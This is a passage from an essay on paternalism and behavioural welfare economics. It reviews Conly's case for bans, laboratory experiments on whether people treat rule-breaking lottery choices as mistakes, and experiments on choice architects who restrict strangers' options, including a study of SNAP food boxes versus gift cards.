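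Sunstein himself has moved some way in this direction. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), he proposes only a working presumption that regulators should respect people's choices about their own lives when those choices are informed and unbiased enough. Regulators could set the presumption aside on welfare grounds.

The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further than any of them. She keeps people's own goals as the standard but gives up the promise to leave people free to refuse. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argued that people predictably choose bad means to their own long-term ends, and that the state may therefore forbid some of those choices if a ban works and does more good than harm. Cigarettes are her best-known example. If most smokers want long and healthy lives, a warning label that half of them ignore serves that half worse, by their own standards, than a ban would. Anyone who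 defends nudges only because they help people reach their own goals will find this argument hard to answer.

Conly has since extended the argument in *The Limits of Liberty*. In an October 2026 Jacobin interview, *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?*, she compares liberty to toothpaste, which is valuable only for what it does. She argues that a liberty is worth having if its good consequences outweigh its bad ones. Some liberties, such as the liberty to vote, easily meet this test, but others don't, and "losing those liberties is no loss". According to the interviewer, she supports bans on cigarettes and on spreading "dangerous falsehoods", as well as limits on restaurant portions and on how much meat people may eat. The meat limits and the ban on falsehoods presumably protect other people at least as much as the people they restrict.

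A mistake about people's goals does much more harm under a ban than under a nudge. Jane may mean it when she says she would rather enjoy her food than live to a great age. If the director moves the cake, Jane can still take it, but if the state forbids large portions, she loses something she wants for the sake of a goal she doesn't have. Conly can reply that few people are like Jane and that the rest gain more than those few lose. That may be true, but the policy then serves most people's goals while leaving Jane worse off, as judged by herself.

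Jane may also value deciding for herself what to eat. If she does, a standard built from her values has to count that, even though Conly denies that liberty is valuable for its own sake. Pettigrew makes a similar point about nudges. Asking someone whether she is glad of the choice she made isn't enough, because she may be glad of it and still wish that nobody had steered her into it.

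## Experiments on choosers: do people see their own choices as mistakes?

Sugden guessed that people seldom think of their own choices as errors, but he had no data. Other economists have tested this in the laboratory. They ask people which rules they want their choices to follow, give them choices in which they are likely to break those rules, and then point out the conflict. Someone who then changes her choice is treating it as a mistake by a standard she picked herself. This method tests people's own standards about as directly as possible, but it covers only whether their choices are consistent with one another.

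### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran an experiment of this kind with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. All the choices were between lotteries with stated chances of winning up to $30. Economists have long treated the six rules in the experiment as basic to rational choice.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
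| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A when only A and B are on offer |
| Dominance | If A is at least as likely as B to pay more than any amount you name, pick A |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B, and B over C, pick A over C |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, pick a gamble between A and C over the same gamble between B and C |
| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, swapping that part for another in both should not change your pick |
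| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, pick A over B every time |

Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or choose for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in six control rules, each the opposite of a real one, and six meaningless ones. The control rule for transitivity, for example, required anyone who picked A over B and B over C to take C over A. A participant who only wanted to please the experimenters or save effort would have accepted these as readily as the real rules.

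At the end, a roll of the dice selected one of each person's decisions to pay out in real money. If it was a lottery question, she played the lottery she had picked. If it was a decision about transitivity, she first chose between A and B and between B and C. If she had accepted the rule, she then automatically got A over C and played A. If she hadn't, she chose between A and C herself. People earned about $14 on average, including $7 for turning up.

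After deciding about the rules, everyone answered 33 lottery questions, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to produce as many violations as possible. In one example, a black lottery gives a 20 per cent chance of $10, a grey one a 40 per cent chance of $6, and a white one a 20 per cent chance of $7. A participant who picks black from all three, but grey when white isn't available, breaks the rule about irrelevant alternatives, like the restaurant customers who switch between chicken and steak when frogs' legs are on the menu. A diner might learn something about the kitchen from the menu, but the participant learns nothing about the other two lotteries from white. White is a worse version of black, and it may make black look good by comparison.

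Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed her both choices beside the rule she had accepted, and explained in neutral language that following the rule would have led to a different choice. She could take black both times, take grey both times, give up the rule, or leave everything as it was. Her payment could depend on her revised decisions, so she had a reason to take them seriously.

About 85 per cent of participants accepted each real rule, compared with about 10 per cent for each control rule. But accepting a rule did not help people follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance. The table shows what people did when they saw the conflicts.

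| Rule | Accepted the rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
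| All six | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The last three columns are shares of conflicts rather than people, so someone who broke many rules counts many times. In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choice, or made new choices that still broke the rule.

When people resolved a conflict between a choice and a rule, they changed the choice to fit the rule 79 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the control rules. So many participants regarded their first choice as a mistake, and most were not just obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

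The 37 per cent of conflicts in which people changed nothing are harder to interpret. People may have thought the rule was good in general but wrong for this case, or they may not have understood the conflict, or been tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some evidence of tiredness in a version where choosing for oneself cost a dollar. People left 33 per cent of conflicts unchanged at their first opportunity to revise, and 65 per cent at their last.

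A less encouraging follow-up with 500 people online covered only independence, the most complicated rule. When people saw that they had broken it, they changed their choices to fit in 31 per cent of conflicts. People who had accepted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that one just as often. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change the choice as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people changed their choices because they saw an error, one would expect careful reasoners to do so at least as often as the others. Some of the lower scorers may have trusted the rule over their own judgement.

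Accepting a rule in a one-hour session is also weak evidence that the rule is one of a person's values. A student may think transitivity is sensible without having the steady attachment to it that Tiberius expects of a value.

### Why other experimenters find fewer mistakes

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reran Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis on the original data and got the same figures. But that analysis treats each choice as if it came from a different person, and it gives the most weight to the rules with the most questions. When they corrected for this and analyzed each rule separately, people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

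They conclude that people don't see violations of the other four rules as mistakes. This goes too far, at least for consistency, because people corrected 79 per cent of those conflicts. The comparison fails mainly because only 5 per cent of participants had accepted the opposite rule, which left almost nobody for comparison. The conclusion is more convincing for independence and dominance, where people often changed nothing and the samples were larger. Both rules involve comparing combinations of chances, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may endorse such a rule without being able to see when they have broken it. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) report in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* that people keep breaking the dominance rule even after training.

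Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. People who had accepted and broken the rule changed their choices to fit it in 21 per cent of cases on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The corresponding figures in the original laboratory experiment were 71 and 17 per cent. The effect was still present online but much smaller, and most violations remained. Inattention probably contributed, since 78 per cent of participants accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, which means at least 29 per cent accepted both.

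Independence has been controversial for much longer. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on a version of it, then broke that rule himself in 1952 when the French economist Maurice Allais gave him a pair of choices. Savage reconsidered, changed his answer and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais maintained that breaking the rule could be perfectly reasonable. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues find that noise can't explain the pattern in choices like these, so people who break the rule are following a systematic preference. They could still reject that preference on reflection, as Savage did.

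Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, contrast Nielsen and Rehbeck's method with one used by the economists Humphrey and Kruse, who gave people arguments about their particular choices instead of an abstract rule. Humphrey and Kruse's 147 participants faced two Allais-type choices. In each, 75 of the 100 tickets paid the same whichever lottery a person took, so under Savage's rule those tickets should not have affected the choice. Participants who had broken the rule read Savage's argument for following it, while those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again.

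After seeing the arguments, 32 of the 60 people who had broken the rule followed it, but 33 of the 87 who had followed it broke it. The share of participants who broke the rule therefore barely changed from about 41 per cent. If only the first group had seen an argument, the experiment would have seemed to show that most violations are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a rule and its consequences but no reason for breaking it, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments' results. For this rule, though, the difference is smaller, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices in only about a third of conflicts.

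Herweg and colleagues kept Nielsen and Rehbeck's basic design but removed several features that might have favoured the rules. They dropped the control rules, which could make the real ones look good by contrast, and called each rule a "choice assistant". They let people review all their choices under a rule together, including those that already fitted it. They also displayed the lotteries in a way that gave people a reason to break the rules, as in this pair:

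| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30. Lottery 1 also gives a 42 per cent chance of €9, compared with 38 per cent for Lottery 2, so dominance requires choosing Lottery 1. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. A person who dreads this regret may choose Lottery 2 even though she knows that it gives a lower chance of €9.

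The main experiment had 237 participants in Bonn and tested the rules of dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. Acceptance ranged from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify fewer than half of the participants individually. Of those participants, 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent broke one only by mistake, and 52 per cent broke at least one intentionally and none by mistake.

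Herweg and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap between their result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The way the lotteries were displayed mattered little. When 112 more people saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, nobody broke the dominance rule, but violations of the other three rules were still mostly intentional. The choice of whom to count mattered far more. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share of the classifiable violations fell from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance. The other design changes may explain some of the remaining gap, but nobody has tested them separately.

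So the two teams are partly answering different questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck's restriction is right for asking whether people who accept a rule and then break it would change the rule or their choice. But an economist who wants to know how many violations are mistakes by the choosers' own standards has to include the people who never wanted the rule, because by their standards they did nothing wrong.

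Herweg and colleagues' count is also biased, because it treats inaction unevenly. If a bored participant broke a rule and then changed nothing, they count her as having broken it intentionally if she had turned the rule down, but as unclear if she had accepted it. In about 70 per cent of the intentional cases, the participant had not changed her mind about the rule between the start and the end, so it is hard to tell conviction from indifference.

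Of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives is the one people most plausibly hold themselves to. The result for that rule held up in both the stricter analysis and the new sample, and Herweg and colleagues did not test it. The experiments on transitivity gave conflicting results, and the evidence on independence supports Allais's view at least as much as Savage's.

### Thinking again about a retirement plan

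An experimenter can also show people that two of their choices conflict without first asking them to accept a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this with 596 Cornell students, who made imaginary investment choices that set their yearly spending in retirement. The students saw the same choice described in different ways. One screen might show an investment as a 50 per cent chance followed by another 50 per cent chance, while a different screen might show it as a single 25 per cent chance.

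When a student's answers differed, Benjamin and colleagues showed her both screens and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. She could keep both answers, change one or change both. To check whether people would revise anything if prompted, they also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for another session a few weeks later made their answers consistent in 46 per cent of the conflicting pairs, but changed only about 2 per cent of the pairs that already agreed.

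By the end of the second session, these students were inconsistent in 8 per cent of the possible cases, down from 22 per cent at the start. For the two-step and one-step gambles, the rate fell from 26 to 9 per cent. Their answers at the ends of the two sessions matched 72 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for their answers at the beginnings. This four-point difference is weak evidence that the students were not just making their answers consistent at random, since random changes would not be expected to bring the two sessions' answers closer together.

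One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students took a different risk at fifty depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment or had never been offered one. They did this in about 14 per cent of possible cases at both the start and the end. Benjamin and colleagues accept that these students may really care about what they gave up.

They also asked people why they had changed their answers. In 46 per cent of cases, people said they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38 per cent, they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both replies as support for the rules, since thinking may have helped the second group understand their own preferences. But people in the second group did not say that their earlier choice was wrong for them at the time. Infante and colleagues would say that these people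 may have had no settled preference until the questions led them to form one.

Even so, the method has an advantage over the corrections economists have usually proposed, because the chooser decides which of two conflicting choices to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel leave that decision to an economist. The chooser's decision is most convincing when the two screens describe the same gamble in different words, because it's then hard to think of any goal that answering differently would serve.

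None of these experiments examines what people want the money for. Bill, who ate fatty food for years without a second thought, could satisfy all six rules, and so could the man who counts grass. A smoker who methodically set out to ruin his health would be more consistent than the hiker who keeps trying to quit. The experiments can show that a person has failed to follow her own rules for choosing, but not whether Marta should want prayer more than mathematics. They also give an observer no reason to call her choice a mistake just because he would have chosen differently.

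### Paying for restraint

Sugden wanted to know how many people use devices to restrain themselves. Someone who gives up money or freedom to prevent a later choice is telling others that she expects to choose badly. Such evidence concerns debts and habits that matter more to people than a $10 lottery.

The economist Hunt Allcott and his co-authors have studied smartphone users and payday borrowers who pay to restrict themselves. Payday loans are small, expensive loans due when the borrower is next paid. A borrower who pays for help in staying out of debt evidently sees a problem in how she borrows, but she isn't asking for a ban. She may still want to be able to borrow in an emergency.

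An observer who treats such restrictions as proof of error also has to decide which of a person's conflicting judgements is truly her own. If a phone user sets a limit for tomorrow and then wants another half-hour when tomorrow comes, the observer sides with her earlier judgement. Most people who set limits would probably agree with him, at least while setting them. But Hausman's doubt about his friend and the chocolate mousse applies here too, since the user's decision to set the limit may be no more truly her own than her later wish to break it.

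## Experiments on people who restrict others' choices

A phone user who sets her own limit for tomorrow decides which of her judgements to follow, whereas a limit set by an observer imposes the observer's judgement on her. To study how observers reach such judgements, economists have made some participants in experiments choice architects, who decide which options a stranger may have. An architect earns the same whatever the stranger ends up with, so she has no financial reason to remove an option. By varying what she knows about the stranger, experimenters can work out which standard she applies.

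### Making strangers wait for their money

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, ran an experiment in Cologne with 303 choice architects. Each architect saw several menus of three options for a future participant, the chooser. Every option paid one sum on the day of the experiment and another six months later, and options that paid more on the day paid less in total. The architect could remove one, two or none of the options from each menu. The table shows one of the menus and how many architects removed each option.

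| Paid on the day | Paid six months later | Total | Architects who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | €15 | 5% |
| €2 | €9 | €11 | 15% |
| €4 | €2 | €6 | 31% |

The pattern was the same for the other menus. About 45 per cent of architects enforced a minimum of patience. They removed impatient options, and never removed an option while leaving a less patient one on the menu. Another 38 per cent, whom Ambuehl and his co-authors call libertarians, never removed anything. For each extra euro that a chooser would lose by taking an impatient option, the share of architects who removed that option rose by about three percentage points.

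An architect who only wanted to give her opinion could do so more easily by writing the chooser a message or clicking a button that put a warning beside an option. Removing the €4 option changed only whether he could have it. It could not spare him the strain of resisting temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and then received the highest-ranked one that the architect had left on the menu.

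In 65 per cent of the cases where architects removed an option, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." In about a quarter of cases, they said the smaller menu was worse. Those cases are hard to explain, though some of the architects may have been careless.

Economists who defend this sort of restriction often say that immediate rewards tempt people away from their own long-term plans. An architect who agreed would have less reason to restrict choices when no option paid immediately. So in one round, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments by a week. Architects chose more patiently for themselves under the delay and expected choosers to do the same, but they removed at least as many options as they did without it. The slight increase could be due to chance. They seem to have disapproved of impatience even when immediate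 temptation wasn't the cause.

This finding counts against the charitable view that the architects were protecting choosers from temptation. Someone who does that can be trying to judge the chooser by his own values, since he may have planned to wait and may later wish he had. But people can disapprove of impatience in general without believing either of these things about the chooser.

Still, the architects gave some weight to the chooser's own view when they knew it. In another part of the experiment, they learned whether he called himself patient or impatient, and whether he was happy with that or often regretted his decisions. On average, they let an impatient chooser who was happy take about €0.31 more on the day than an impatient chooser with regrets. That is a small difference when he could take up to €5 early, but architects applying an internal standard would also let the happy chooser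 take more.

Ambuehl and colleagues also tried removing any values that an architect could dispute. They replaced the later payment with one in an experimental currency, which the chooser could exchange for euros the same day at a rate only he knew. His choice now depended on the exchange rate instead of his patience, so architects had no values to disapprove of. They restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful in 12 per cent of these rounds, less than half the rate in ordinary rounds (26 per cent).

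### Projecting ideals and projecting mistakes

An architect who knows nothing about a stranger may reason from her own case in two ways. She may always take money early, wish she didn't, and assume that the stranger shares her weakness. She will then remove the early options that she can't resist herself, which Ambuehl and colleagues call projecting her mistakes. Or she may always wait, think waiting is right, and assume that the stranger wants to wait or ought to. She will then also remove the early options, but because she is projecting her ideals.

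An experimenter can observe how patiently an architect chooses but not how patient she thinks she should be. He therefore can't directly measure her mistake, which is the amount by which her choice falls short of her ideal. Ambuehl and his co-authors assume that people who choose more patiently tend to have more patient ideals and to fall short of them by less. Under that assumption, patient architects should restrict strangers less if they project their mistakes, because they see little weakness in themselves, and more if they project their ideals. Architects who judged the population accurately would restrict strangers to the same degree however patient they were.

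The architects had made choices for themselves online three to six days before they came to the laboratory. Those choices had a different format, which made it hard for the architects to copy their earlier answers. Among the architects who restricted anyone, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did. This result fits the projection of ideals and contradicts the projection of mistakes.

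The gap grew to about €1.60 when architects had to pick a single option for the chooser rather than leave the decision to him. Libertarians followed the same pattern in this task. Their views about what was good for the chooser were much like everyone else's, and they differed only in refusing to enforce them. One of them wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

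The term "projecting ideals" covers two beliefs. An architect may think that strangers *share* her ideals, in which case she is trying to apply an internal standard but is mistaken about what they value. If she thinks instead that they *ought* to share her ideals, she is applying an external standard. More patient architects will restrict choices more under either belief, so the correlation between patience and restriction doesn't show which belief they hold. It also doesn't establish that patience causes the restriction, since researchers can't assign patience at random.

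Architects' beliefs about other people may help explain their restrictions. In the *false consensus effect*, which psychologists described in the 1970s, people overestimate how many others would choose as they do. Ambuehl and colleagues asked architects to guess how ten earlier participants had chosen from the full menus, and rewarded accurate guesses. Among architects who restricted anyone, the least patient guessed about €1.30 higher than the most patient did when estimating how much others would take on the day. These guesses predicted the restrictions even better than the architects' own patience did.

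The false consensus effect can lead a patient architect to restrict people more than she means to. She expects most strangers to wait, as she would, so she assumes a strict limit will affect hardly anyone. Patient and impatient architects expected their limits to change about the same share of choices, 9.5 per cent on average, but the patient architects' limits changed more. In the most patient quarter of these architects, 29.5 per cent underestimated how many choices their limits would change, compared with 9 per cent in the least patient quarter.

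Ambuehl and his co-authors conclude that the interventions were misguided even by the architects' own aims. That is fair when comparing patient and impatient architects, but most architects made the opposite error. They overestimated how many choices their limits would change, perhaps because people asked to guess a distribution tend to spread their guesses too evenly. The limits would have changed only 5.6 per cent of choices on average. Telling a separate group of architects how earlier participants had chosen reduced neither the false consensus nor the projection.

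Participants also projected their ideals when Ambuehl and colleagues asked them about real policies, namely higher taxes on alcohol and tobacco in Switzerland. The participants lived in Germany and would not have to pay these taxes. People who went on drinking binges more often were less in favour of the alcohol tax, and smokers were less in favour of the tobacco tax. Heavy drinkers who projected their mistakes would instead have wanted to protect the Swiss from drink. This evidence is weaker than the laboratory results, because a smoker might also oppose a Swiss tax for fear that Germany will copy it. But participants who set stricter limits in the laboratory also tended to support the taxes, which suggests that the experiment measured an attitude people have outside it.

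### What a chooser gains by knowing the odds

In Mill's case of the unsafe bridge, a man's freedom to cross depends on whether he knows about the danger. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested whether people also make a stranger's freedom to choose depend on what the stranger knows. The chooser could have €15 for certain or a lottery worth €16 on average, with an 80 per cent chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. Another person, the architect, could let the chooser decide or impose either option. The architect always knew the odds, but the chooser might not.

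In the first of two experiments, 300 architects decided whether to intervene for choosers who would either learn a lottery's exact odds or only watch it play out between zero and a thousand times. The more the chooser would learn, the less often architects intervened. In the second experiment, 600 architects intervened 22 per cent of the time when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8 per cent of the time when the chooser knew them exactly.

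One result fits this pattern badly. When the chooser had an even chance of learning the odds or learning nothing, architects intervened 31 per cent of the time, more often than when he was certain to know nothing. Grossmann speculates that architects may have become more willing to intervene as the session went on, since they always made this decision after the other two.

Mill also thought that a warning was better than force when there was time for one, and most architects agreed. When they could decide whether a chooser learned the odds, about 80 per cent let him learn them. Among architects who could both withhold the odds and impose an option, those who withheld the odds imposed an option 24 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who shared them. Grossmann estimates that about 3 per cent of architects keep a chooser ignorant and then treat his ignorance as a reason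 to overrule him.

Other architects may have influenced choices by withholding information. An architect who prefers the certain €15, and expects people to avoid a lottery with unknown odds, can steer them towards the €15 by not revealing the odds. Architects who believed that ignorance would push choosers towards the option the architects themselves preferred were about 13 percentage points less likely to share the odds. Grossmann had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but officials could easily do the same thing. He suggests that governments leave exaggerated fears about smoking uncorrected because the fears discourage people from smoking.

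### When the architect knows what the chooser would want

In the hardest test for the architects, the chooser did not know the odds, but he had already said what he would choose at several possible odds. The architect knew which option he would have picked if he had known the true odds, and she could give it to him. An architect who followed Mill would either leave the chooser alone or impose that option, and would give no weight to her own taste.

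To measure how much weight architects gave their own taste, Grossmann scores each option with a simple formula:

*W* = φ*U* + (1 − φ)*V*

*U* is 1 if the architect prefers the option herself and 0 if she doesn't. *V* is the same for the chooser, and φ is the weight on the architect's own preference. φ was estimated at 0.43 when architects knew what the chooser would want and 0.29 when they had to guess. The margins of error are wide and overlap heavily, so there is no good evidence that architects became more self-centred when they knew more. Grossmann puts the weight at about a third overall, and it was clearly above zero in both cases. He cites a similar result from Buckle and Luhan (2023), where financial advisers who could override an investor's decision relied on both the investor's preferences and their own.

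When φ is below one half, as it is with a weight of a third, the option the chooser prefers always scores higher, even if the architect dislikes it. But Grossmann's model also adds random variation to the scores, because people don't follow a formula exactly, and this variation was large. With φ at 0.43, the model implies that an architect who disagreed with the chooser and intervened would impose the chooser's preferred option only about 53 per cent of the time.

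When the architect and the chooser prefer the same option, nothing in the model favours any other. The model implies that the architect will impose the shared preference about 71 per cent of the time, whichever option it is. In the experiment, however, the rate depended strongly on which option they both preferred.

| What both preferred | Architects who intervened | Imposed the shared preference |
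|---|---|---|
| The certain €15 | 54 | 43 (79.6%) |
| The lottery | 23 | 12 (52.2%) |

The architects in the second row liked the lottery themselves and knew that the chooser would have picked it, yet nearly half of them made him take the €15. Neither projection nor an internal standard explains that decision. Grossmann infers that architects also follow a "cosmic ideal", by which some options seem more proper to impose on other people. He suggests that regret might explain it. An architect who imposes the lottery becomes responsible for the one-in-five chance that the chooser gets nothing, while nobody will blame her for imposing a certain €15.

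The result comes from only 77 people, all of whom had decided to intervene, and Grossmann hadn't planned this comparison either. About a fifth of the architects in the first row imposed the lottery although both sides preferred the €15, so some of them were probably confused. But confusion should have affected both rows about equally, and it doesn't explain why architects imposed the safe option so much more often.

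If the explanation is right, an observer's own choices are an imperfect guide to what she will impose on others. A woman who would accept a risky operation for herself may still refuse to consent to one for her unconscious husband, even if she knows he would have wanted it. She would be applying a rule about what one person may risk on another's behalf, rather than projecting her tastes on to him.

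### Food boxes or gift cards

The architects and choosers in Cologne came from the same pool, and a chooser who lost an option lost a few euros. In another experiment, reported in *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,997 US residents, including taxpayers, as architects. Each made decisions for one recipient of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), an American government program that gives poor households money they can spend only on food.

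The recipient would get six monthly deliveries of either gift cards or a box of groceries that cost between $55 and $75. Recipients could use the cards at a wide range of shops, but not for groceries, and could buy alcohol, tobacco and lottery tickets with the petrol-station cards. For eight card values between $0 and $130, the architect decided whether to impose the box or let the recipient choose between the box and the cards. The architects knew that only one recipient in twenty was real. If the recipient was real, one of the architect's decisions would take effect.

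About 8 per cent of architects never imposed the box, and another 12 per cent did so only when the cards were worth nothing. Another 13 per cent imposed it even when the cards were worth $130, roughly twice what the box cost. Most of the others imposed the box at low card values and let the recipient choose at higher ones. The card value at which an architect switched can serve as a measure of how restrictive she was.

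Spite doesn't explain these decisions. When architects divided $50 between the recipient and a random taxpayer, 90 per cent gave the recipient more than half. Concern about nutrition doesn't explain them either. Ambuehl and colleagues showed some architects a box that met the American Heart Association's guidelines and others a box that matched what SNAP recipients typically eat. Architects thought the first box would improve the recipient's diet and the second would not, but the two groups were almost equally restrictive.

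The architects cared more about vices. Some read that drinking was common among SNAP recipients and that the petrol-station cards could buy alcohol, tobacco and lottery tickets. Others read that recipients drank no more often than other Americans and spent half as much on alcohol. Both texts were true. Architects who read the first text required the cards to be worth about $6 more than the others did before letting the recipient choose.

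### Three motives for restricting aid

In a separate set of decisions, architects had to pick the box or the cards for the recipient and could not let him choose. Here they paid close attention to what he wanted. They required the cards to be worth about $19 more before picking them if they learned that he valued the box at more than $70, and about $14 less if they learned that he valued it at less than $70.

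Architects who defer to a recipient in this way, but aren't sure what he wants, have a good reason to let him choose. Suppose the cards are worth $65, and the architect thinks the recipient is equally likely to value the box at $40 or at $100. If she picks for him, she should pick the box, because it is worth $70 to him on average. But if he picks for himself, he will take the cards in the first case and the box in the second, and get something worth $82.50 on average. An architect who cares only about giving him what he prefers should therefore be more willing to let him choose than to pick the cards for him. Yet about 40 per cent of architects required the cards to be worth the same amount before doing either, as if letting him choose had no advantage.

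To explain this, Ambuehl and colleagues fitted a model with three motives for imposing the box.

- *The welfare motive* is the architect's belief that the recipient misjudges what the box is worth to him.
- *The subjection motive* is a wish to limit the recipient's options, apart from any benefit to him.
- *The absolutist motive* is a conviction that aid should take the form of food, however much the alternative is worth.

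The welfare motive was weak. According to the estimates, the typical architect thinks the box is worth $10.61 to the recipient plus 0.849 times his own valuation. If he values it at $100, she thinks it is worth $95.51 to him. The subjection motive was stronger. Architects would accept what they judged to be a loss of up to $6.79 to the recipient in order to limit his options. About 15 per cent of architects were absolutists.

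In the example, letting the recipient choose raised what he could expect by $12.50, from $70 to $82.50. That is more than $6.79, so an architect with a typical subjection motive would let him choose. If she instead thought he valued the box at either $60 or $80, it would still be worth $70 to him on average, but choosing for himself would get him only $72.50. The $2.50 gain would be too small to outweigh her wish to limit his options, so she would impose the box.

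Ambuehl and his co-authors then used the model to simulate what architects would do with cards worth $65 if one thing about them changed.

| Simulated change | Architects who impose the box |
|---|---|
| None | 52.1% |
| They accept the recipient's own valuation of the box | 44.8% |
| None of them is an absolutist | 43.9% |
| They have no wish to limit his options | 28.7% |
| They have correct beliefs about recipients' valuations | 29.2% |

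These percentages come from a model, and nobody has observed architects who have no wish to limit options. The estimated strength of that motive depends on how much architects defer to recipients. When Ambuehl and his co-authors set deference very low in the model, the estimate fell from $6.79 to $1.39. But such low deference is hard to reconcile with how strongly architects responded when they learned the recipient's valuation. Ambuehl (2023), in *Paternalism in the Welfare State*, registered the plan to measure the motives and simulate accurate beliefs before the experiment began.

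The experiment can't determine why people want to limit a recipient's options. They may enjoy control, think that people on welfare don't deserve a choice, or feel bound by a social norm. An architect with any of these motives may wish the recipient well and still restrict his options for a reason unrelated to his good.

On average, strong Republicans required the cards to be worth about $74 before they would let the recipient choose, compared with about $54 for strong Democrats. In the model, the gap between right and left comes mainly from the two motives unrelated to the recipient's welfare. About 20 per cent of right-leaning architects were absolutists, compared with 8 per cent of left-leaning ones, and the wish to limit options was also stronger on the right. Architects required about $4 more if the recipient was black than if he was white. That difference was only marginally significant,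 and conservative architects accounted for all of it. Architects who received SNAP benefits themselves were less restrictive.

### Wrong about what recipients want

Architects greatly overestimated how much recipients valued the box. They thought recipients valued it at $74.75 on average, but the actual average was $48.10. When the cards were worth $60, the architects' decisions forced 32.5 per cent of all recipients to take the box even though they would have preferred the cards. Architects thought this figure was 12.9 per cent.

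Ambuehl and colleagues suggest several explanations. Architects may assume that recipients value groceries as they do, which would be another example of the false consensus effect. Architects tend to have higher incomes, so they may be used to paying more for food. They may also picture an average recipient and forget that a standard box will suit few people exactly.

The simulation with correct beliefs assumes that architects would accept the right figure and act on it, which people don't always do. In Cologne, the false consensus effect persisted even after people received accurate information about what others had chosen. Ambuehl and his co-authors also cite an experiment in Kenya by Hickman (2024), in which people in extreme poverty overestimated how much their peers would spend on alcohol and cigarettes. Correcting these estimates hardly changed how willing they were to restrict their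 peers' choices. Officials who publish surveys of what aid recipients want may therefore change fewer minds than the simulation predicts.

### What would change an architect's mind

These experiments point to three main causes of restriction, which differ in what might persuade an architect to stop. For example, a cafeteria director might want to hide Jane's cream cake. If the director believes that Jane secretly wants to eat less cake, Jane can correct her. If the director believes that Jane ought to want less, she is applying her own ideals, and Jane would have to change the director's values rather than her beliefs about what Jane wants. If the director dislikes letting customers with free meal vouchers order dessert, nothing Jane could prove about what is good for her would change the director's mind.

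In the food experiment, correcting architects' beliefs and removing their wish to limit options each eliminated nearly half of the simulated restriction. These effects can't be added together, because many architects restricted options only when they had both reasons. A slight wish to limit someone's options may have no effect unless the architect also wrongly believes that the person won't mind.

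Reasons unrelated to a person's welfare, such as an observer's own principles, can also lead the observer to give that person *more* options. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin ran online experiments, with real stakes, on providing health care and legal aid to poor people. In these, 73 per cent of participants made choices that did not fit a concern for welfare alone. Motives other than welfare were weaker, but still common, when the experiments used more neutral goods. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, Caspi and his co-authors also found people willing to pay so that tenants facing eviction could choose between cash and a lawyer, even if they expected the tenants to take the cash. These participants could not force a lawyer on anyone, and they may feel differently about tenants than about people on welfare.

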